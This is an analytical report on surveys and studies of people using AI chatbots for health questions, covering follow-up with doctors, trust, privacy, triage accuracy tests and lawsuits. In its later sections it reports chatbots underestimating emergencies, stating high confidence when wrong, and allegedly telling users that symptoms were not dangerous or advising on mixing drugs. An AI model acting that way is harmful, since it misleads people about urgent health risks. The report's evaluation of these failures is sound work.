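### Whether people follow up with a doctor

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they followed up with a professional. People who did not follow up make up about 12% of all adults for physical health and 9% for mental health.

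KFF didn't ask what people would have done without AI, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether it replaced a doctor's visit. A person who asks how much protein is in lentils has no reason to follow up with a doctor, and neither does someone who wants help understanding notes from yesterday's appointment. Many of those who did see a doctor probably had an appointment already.

KFF reports that younger adults are more likely to use AI and then not follow up. Among all adults under 30, 21% had done this for physical health, about twice the share among older adults, and 16% had done it for mental health. These shares depend on both how many people use AI and how many of those users skip the follow-up.

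| Adults | Used AI | Used AI and didn't follow up | Share of users who didn't follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health, under 30 | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Physical health, all ages | 29% | 12% | 42% |
| Mental health, under 30 | 28% | 16% | 57% |
| Mental health, all ages | 16% | 9% | 58% |

For physical health, young users are less likely than other users to see a doctor afterwards, perhaps because their complaints are less serious or because fewer of them have a doctor. For mental health, young users follow up about as often as everyone else, and the higher share among young adults comes entirely from their greater use of AI.

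AI has not replaced doctors as a source of health information. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, and Pew found that 85% get it from providers at least sometimes. Some people use AI to get more out of a visit. In Gallup's survey, 46% of recent users said it had made them more confident talking to a provider. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that patients who have used AI for research come in with "more evolved questions".

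### The 14 million people who skipped a visit

Gallup asked more directly about replacing care. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14% of recent users said they had at least once skipped seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information they got from AI.

Raynes and Maese project this to about 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users that Gallup and West Health count is about 9 million.

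The number of people who answered the question explains most of the mismatch. West Health-Gallup's page lists 2,407 respondents, which is 43% of the 5,660 adults surveyed. If Gallup had asked only the 25% who said they had used AI for health, there would have been about 1,400.

The shares for each subject lead to the same conclusion. Gallup found that 24% of all adults and 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, so recent users must have made up about 41% of adults (24 divided by 59). The other subjects give results between 39% and 42%. Fourteen percent of 40% is 5.6% of adults, or about 15 million people, and rounding can account for the remaining difference.

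Gallup therefore seems to have two counts of users. The 25% probably comes from a general question about healthcare information or advice, and the 40% probably counts everyone who said yes to at least one item on the list of subjects. Someone who asked for a high-protein meal plan could easily say no to the general question and yes to an item on the list. Neither organization explains the difference, but this reading fits the numbers best.

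If so, the projection of 14 million is sound, but 66 million is too low for the number of people who asked AI anything about health in a month. The wider count is about 106 million. If 61% of them used a general chatbot, that is about 65 million adults, compared with the 40 million calculated earlier from the narrower count. An estimated 30 million Americans asking ChatGPT about health each week would then be less than half of the monthly total, which is much easier to believe than three quarters.

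The survey question doesn't support West Health's claim that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". The 84% are almost certainly the people who answered no, and people who hadn't considered seeing a doctor that month would also have answered no.

The 14 million skipped visits can't all be attributed to chatbots, either. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 55% of recent users had used AI built into a web search and 17% had used a wearable device such as a fitness watch. Some people may have skipped a visit because of a summary at the top of a Google page. The 14% also has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, or about 2 million people.

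### Were the visits necessary?

A survey answer about a skipped visit doesn't show whether skipping it was a mistake. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told Swenson and Sanders that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth time off for an appointment. Her answer to Gallup would be the same whether she had stayed at work with a cold, saving herself a morning and leaving the appointment for someone else, or had mistaken pneumonia for a cold and delayed treatment.

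To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what was wrong with each person, and Gallup had no medical records. The people themselves often can't know either. Most minor illnesses clear up without treatment, and a serious one that someone ignored may not become apparent within 30 days.

To answer the question, people also have to guess what they would have done without AI. Someone who was only half inclined to call the doctor may remember the chatbot's answer as the deciding factor, or forget it altogether.

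Gallup's published results also leave out people who saw a doctor only because AI persuaded them to. OpenAI's report describes one such case, in which Ayrin Santoso's mother went to hospital after an AI warning. Without a count of these cases, it is impossible to tell whether AI reduces visits overall. The closest result is in West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, where 22% of recent users said AI had at some time helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. Both figures rely on users' own judgments, and patients who never had a test can't easily know that it was unnecessary.

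A better study would follow two similar groups of patients, one with access to a chatbot and one without, and compare their visits and diagnoses over several months.

### Do people trust the answers?

Surveys seem to disagree about how much people trust AI health advice. A third of recent users in Gallup's survey trust it, more than two thirds of users in KFF's do, and nearly all users in Pew's find it at least somewhat helpful. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports the October survey that included its question about accuracy.

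| Question | Who answered | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: trust or distrust its accuracy | Users in the past 30 days | 33% (4% strongly) | 33% neither | 34% |
| KFF: trust AI to give reliable health information | Users for physical health in the past year | 69% a great deal or a fair amount | – | About 31% |
| Pew, October: how accurate it is | People who get health information from chatbots | 18% highly accurate | About 59% | 23% |
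| Pew, June: how helpful it is | Chatbot health users | 47% extremely or very | 48% somewhat | 5% |

Much of the difference comes from the answer choices. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* reports that a third of recent users chose a neutral answer, "neither trust nor distrust". KFF reports no neutral group. If Gallup had made its neutral respondents choose a side and they had split evenly, about half of recent users would have said they trust AI. Nearly all the neutral respondents would have had to choose trust to bring the total close to KFF's 69%.

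KFF's wording probably accounts for much of the rest, since a person with doubts about a chatbot can still say they trust it "a fair amount". Pew's accuracy question shows the same effect, because most people gave a middle answer, presumably "somewhat accurate". A journalist could accurately write either that only 18% of users consider chatbots highly accurate or that only 23% consider them inaccurate.

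People can find a chatbot helpful without trusting it, as when a patient uses it to understand a lab report but still checks the explanation with a doctor. Pew's scale also makes a favorable result more likely, because it has three favorable answers ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat") and only two unfavorable ones. KFF found that 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

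Most users seem to trust AI health answers moderately, and few seem to trust them strongly. They rate doctors higher. In Pew's October survey, 65% of people who get health information from providers called it highly accurate.

People who use AI for health also trust it much more than those who don't. In KFF's poll, only 18% of adults who hadn't used it for physical health trusted it for health information. In Pew's October survey, 45% of frequent users called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used it less often. Good experiences may build trust, but people who distrust chatbots are also less likely to start using them and more likely to stop. Tamara Ruppart, a director in Los Angeles with a family history of breast cancer, asks the doctors in her husband's family for health advice. She told Swenson and Sanders that using a chatbot for it felt too risky.

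In May, 69% of adults who used AI for health at least monthly told KFF they were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 51% of other adults. KFF did not test whether they could.

The public is more skeptical about emotional support. In June, 36% of adults told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with depression, while 17% said they do more to help. For loneliness, the shares were 39% and 19%. Kikuchi and colleagues report that about half of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt lonely people more than they help, even though young adults are the most likely to use them for emotional support.

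In Gallup's survey, 11% of people who had used AI for health in the past month said it had recommended something they thought was unsafe, 68% said it had not, and 20% were not sure. Gallup asked whether this had "ever" happened, so the 11% isn't a monthly rate. It is also a poor guide to how often AI gives unsafe advice, because users would miss bad advice that sounds sensible and may mistake good advice for bad.

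### Medical records and privacy

Many people give chatbots their medical information despite worrying about what happens to it. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded something like a test result or a doctor's note. That is 13% of all adults, or about 35 million people. Among adults under 30, the share was 19%.

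Of the people who had uploaded their records, 65% were worried about privacy, although only a quarter were very worried. They may have decided that an explanation of a test result was worth the risk, particularly if the result arrived before they could talk to their doctor.

Pew asked chatbot health users how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information. Of these, 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Pew asked a hypothetical question while KFF asked what people had done, but the results are consistent if many of the "somewhat comfortable" group have already uploaded such information.

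Singh told Swenson and Sanders that most AI tools let users keep their data out of the training of future models, but users have to find the setting and turn it on. Swenson and Sanders also recall that in the summer of 2025, people using Google found private ChatGPT conversations on a public website, without the users' knowledge. In January, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in its new health space, but the 230 million people had asked their questions in ordinary ChatGPT.

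## Whether the answers help the people who are counted

The 230 million figure measures demand. OpenAI would have counted the same number of people in January whether ChatGPT's health answers were excellent or a third of them were dangerous. Bad answers might eventually drive users away, but only if users noticed, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually can't judge the reply.

### The debate at the launch

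Supporters saw the size of the audience as a reason to build a health product. OpenAI argued that hundreds of millions of people already asked ChatGPT about health and that people's medical information was scattered across portals, apps and PDFs, so they should have a protected space where ChatGPT could use their records. Fidji Simo told reporters that ChatGPT "has infinite time to research and explain things", according to Axios.

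Critics argued that with so large an audience, any fault would reach many people. Aidan Moher asked what could go wrong when "a hypochondriac with a headache" uses a program trained to support its users' biases. Others worried about privacy. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers data held by providers and insurers, among others, but not what people type into a chatbot. Axios added that a court could order OpenAI to hand over health chats.

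Anil Dash, a technology advocate, thought that giving medical information to a chatbot "isn't a good idea". But he also thought that ChatGPT is easier to understand than medical jargon, easier to get than the care most people can afford, and often roughly right, especially compared with WebMD or Reddit.

Some of the product's critics accept that the demand is real. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the best-known critical study of ChatGPT Health, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited. The disagreement is over how good the answers are and what they should be compared with.

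### What a chatbot knows and what a user gets out of it

Chatbots diagnose much more accurately from a complete case description written by a doctor than from an ordinary person's description of the problem. In an Oxford-led randomized study by Bean and colleagues, cited in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. Diagnostic accuracy fell from about 95% with the written cases to about 35% when lay people asked the questions. *SymptomAI* attributes most of the drop to missing or wrong information from the users.

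Users also decide what to do with the answer. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people tend to let the program gather and analyze information, but combine the result with what else they know and make the final decision themselves. They can therefore sensibly ignore a wrong answer or make a bad decision after a correct one.

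Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether a chatbot gets better information by asking users for it. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, told little more than to keep to health, so the user led the conversation. The other four had the program get more information from the user, in most cases before it suggested any causes. These four were on average about 28% more accurate than the first, and their five suggestions included the right diagnosis roughly three quarters of the time.

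The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and they relied on those reports without confirming them. The program's suggestions were better than those of physicians who read the same conversations. But the physicians couldn't examine anyone or ask questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the program does better than a physician in an ordinary appointment.

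The result for the weakest version matters most for the 230 million people, because in that version the user leads the conversation, which Breda and colleagues note is the default in most consumer chatbots. Someone who types "why am I dizzy" into one may get an answer before mentioning a new blood pressure drug.

Chatbots may also help people get more out of a doctor's visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that led patients through steps, including a list of questions for the doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covered 802 American adults and 866 conversations. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed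 survey, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer.

Tan and colleagues also had physicians rate a sample of the conversations, and the physicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients'. Patients and physicians seem to be judging different things, which is a reason to be cautious about polls in which most users call AI health advice helpful.

Neither Google study had a group without a chatbot, so neither can show whether using one is better than not using one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients, included people who had no exposure to the chatbot. Patients who used it brought its advice to their appointments, and fewer came back for another visit soon afterwards. The researchers don't treat this as proof of better care, because patients who feel well prepared may see less need to return. They also found that models from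 different developers vary widely in how cautious their advice about medication is, which suggests that patients' views of a drug may depend partly on which chatbot they use.

### Judging how urgent a case is

The most widely reported finding against ChatGPT Health is that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. Between January 9 and 11, days after the launch, the researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 short case descriptions in 16 variants each, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, mentioned obstacles to getting care, or added a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

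ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already chosen the correct answer for each case, or two acceptable answers for borderline cases. In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 35% when the patient should stay at home and 48% when the patient should go to the emergency department.

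The 52% error rate is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four case descriptions covering two conditions. One is an asthma attack in a man who has used his inhaler four times without relief. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Each condition appeared once with test results and once without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

In a separate check, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the 64 would lower the error rate to 17%, which shows how much the result depends on which emergencies the researchers choose. The 17% isn't a better estimate, because the mix of cases behind it is just as arbitrary.

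In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one variant of each of the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, then rewrote the cases in a patient's words and had the models reply either freely or with a single letter. The table shows how often the models rated each emergency too low.

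| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Asthma, with measurements | 81% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
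| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-form answers look bad because two language models converted each one to a letter. For ketoacidosis without test results, the answers typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't measure them. That counted as C, which was scored as an error. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought C was appropriate for that case and disagreed that the asthma case had to be D.

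Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that 52% is not the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. They haven't shown that ChatGPT Health was safe, because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work, and they couldn't test it. With the original prompt, the models they did test did much better on asthma with measurements than ChatGPT Health had across its 16 variants. Some of that difference may come from the extra variants, but some is probably a real weakness of the model OpenAI was using.

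The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because people leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what is missing, which the test did not allow. In their own free-answer test, 37% of responses contained a direct question to the patient. Breda and colleagues' experiment suggests that both teams are partly right, because users leave things out and a program that keeps asking gets some of that information.

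A less noticed result from Mount Sinai is that ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 61 of 64 responses when a patient with a minor complaint gave only symptoms. It usually recommended a doctor's visit within weeks. If it answers ordinary users the same way, its most common mistake is sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, contrary to the fear that chatbots mainly keep people away from doctors.

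The other result concerns a banner with the number of a crisis line, which ChatGPT Health could display but showed in only 4 of 14 case descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the risk was the same. The objection about letters and free answers doesn't obviously apply here, since a banner either appears or doesn't.

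Newer models have had lower error rates in later tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses, including 4 of the 50 about high-risk cases. The rate for high-risk cases was therefore 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

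A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help users spot its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots, when asked how sure they were, answered "high" about 96% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they had underestimated an emergency.

### When physicians grade the answers

In June 2026 Pennsylvania State University announced that AI chatbots answer everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. The underlying study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), was based on a week-long competition in the fall of 2024, in which 34 students and staff put real or imagined health problems to a chatbot of their choice. Nine physicians graded the 212 answers on scales from 0 to 5, with only one physician grading each answer.

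An answer counted as accurate if its validity score was at least 3, the score defined as "average". About two thirds of the answers came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the headline figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The two ChatGPT models produced 66 answers, and 55 of them (83%) were accurate by this standard.

The physicians also rated a third of all the answers 3 or higher for potential harm. But the organizers had offered $1,000 for the most harmful submission, along with prizes for the best ones, so some participants were presumably trying to get bad answers. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* puts the error rate at roughly double that of human physicians, although no physicians answered the competition's questions.

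The same caution applies to a study that CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes. The researchers wrote questions designed to push the chatbots toward misinformation, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but doesn't show how often an ordinary question gets a poor answer.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 15,555 real health conversations that people in four countries, including India and Nigeria, had with ChatGPT. Depending on the country, the researchers rated 33% to 48% of the conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those asking for general information. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk response.

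These are the most worrying numbers in the recent research, and they come from outside the United States, as do most of the 230 million. But they are ratings of text, and nobody followed the users to find out whether they came to harm. Because the rates for the two kinds of question differ, the overall rate also depends heavily on what people ask. In Microsoft's study of Copilot, the largest category was general information.

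### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI tests its models with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. For each conversation, physicians write criteria for a good response, such as whether it is accurate, asks for missing context, or tells the person to seek care when they should. The model's score depends on how well its response meets these criteria. This is closer to ordinary use than an exam question with one right answer, but it doesn't measure what people do after reading the response.

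More than 260 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries have helped OpenAI define a good answer. They had given feedback on model responses over 600,000 times by January and over 700,000 times by June. These figures give a sense of OpenAI's effort but, like the 230 million, don't measure how good the answers are.

The comparison OpenAI published in June is better evidence. Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second group of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, across 3,500 responses. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had released to free and paying users in May, above both the first group and the older models. They also found that it missed warning signs less often than the first group did.

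OpenAI chose the conversations and the criteria. A written reply is also only a small part of what a physician does. A doctor in a clinic can press on a sore abdomen or notice that a patient is short of breath. But many people who ask ChatGPT about health want a written explanation, and for them the comparison is fair.

OpenAI also wrote that the share of health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate. A fall from 10% would leave 2.9%, and a fall from 1% would leave 0.29%. With two billion responses a week, those rates would mean 58 million and about 6 million flagged responses a week, respectively.

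OpenAI can fairly say that the main critical studies tested models it has since improved on. The ChatGPT models in Mingole and colleagues' 2024 competition were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and within four months OpenAI had given all users GPT-5.5 Instant. The error rates from those studies shouldn't be applied to later models.

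A newer model isn't automatically safer, though. In the conversations from the four countries, the high-risk rate rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and smaller "mini" models did worse than the full ones. The rate fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the later models harder questions, so this comparison is less controlled than OpenAI's, which gave every model the same conversations. The study's newest model also predates GPT-5.5, so both sets of results could be right.

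### What 1% of 230 million means

If 1% of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received a bad answer, that would be 2.3 million people a week. An error too rare to show up in a study of 200 answers could still reach many people, which is a good reason to test the product carefully.

The 1% is an assumption, so the result isn't an estimate of harm. It also matters whether the 1% refers to people or answers. If 1% of answers are bad and each person gets five, with the errors falling at random, 4.9% of people get at least one bad answer, or about 11 million. The 52% from the Mount Sinai test doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 119 million people a week, since hardly any of the 230 million are having an emergency when they ask.

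A bad answer causes a dangerous delay only if the person has an urgent problem, the answer plays it down, the person follows the answer, and they would probably have got care in time without ChatGPT. The next table uses invented percentages to show how the result changes with them.

| Step | Low guess | People left | High guess | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about health in a week | – | 230 million | – | 230 million |
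| Have an urgent problem | 0.1% | 230,000 | 2% | 4.6 million |
| Get an answer that plays it down | 5% | 11,500 | 40% | 1.8 million |
| Follow the answer | 20% | 2,300 | 60% | 1.1 million |
| Would otherwise have got care in time | 20% | 460 | 60% | 660,000 |

The high result is more than 1,400 times the low one, and no published data rule out either. OpenAI could narrow the range for the first step by publishing the share of health conversations that describe an urgent problem. The last step is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what people would have done without ChatGPT.

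A fair total would subtract people like Ayrin Santoso's mother, who went to hospital after ChatGPT's warning. It could show that ChatGPT prevents more dangerous delays than it causes. It would also have to include other harms, such as a wrong dose or an unnecessary test.

Research on wrong answers often doesn't measure whether they harmed anyone. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues in which only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete medical questions were correct. The reviewers note that the experiment measured neither missed diagnoses nor delayed treatment, so it shows that the answers could mislead people but not that they caused harm.

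### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in 2026 allege harm to particular people. One was brought by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells. According to *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), Winters says the chatbot stopped recommending a doctor and told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". He spent weeks in a recliner. In July 2025 he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot, and survived.

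Winters accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that he wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health, although he fell ill about six months before that product existed. According to FindLaw, OpenAI says that GPT-4o, the model it offered at the time, had safeguards to recognize possible medical crises and encourage people to get professional help. No court had ruled on the claims when these outlets covered the new suit in July 2026.

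The Next Web, citing Futurism, calls this the first known case to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. But the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco in May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege he followed ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*.
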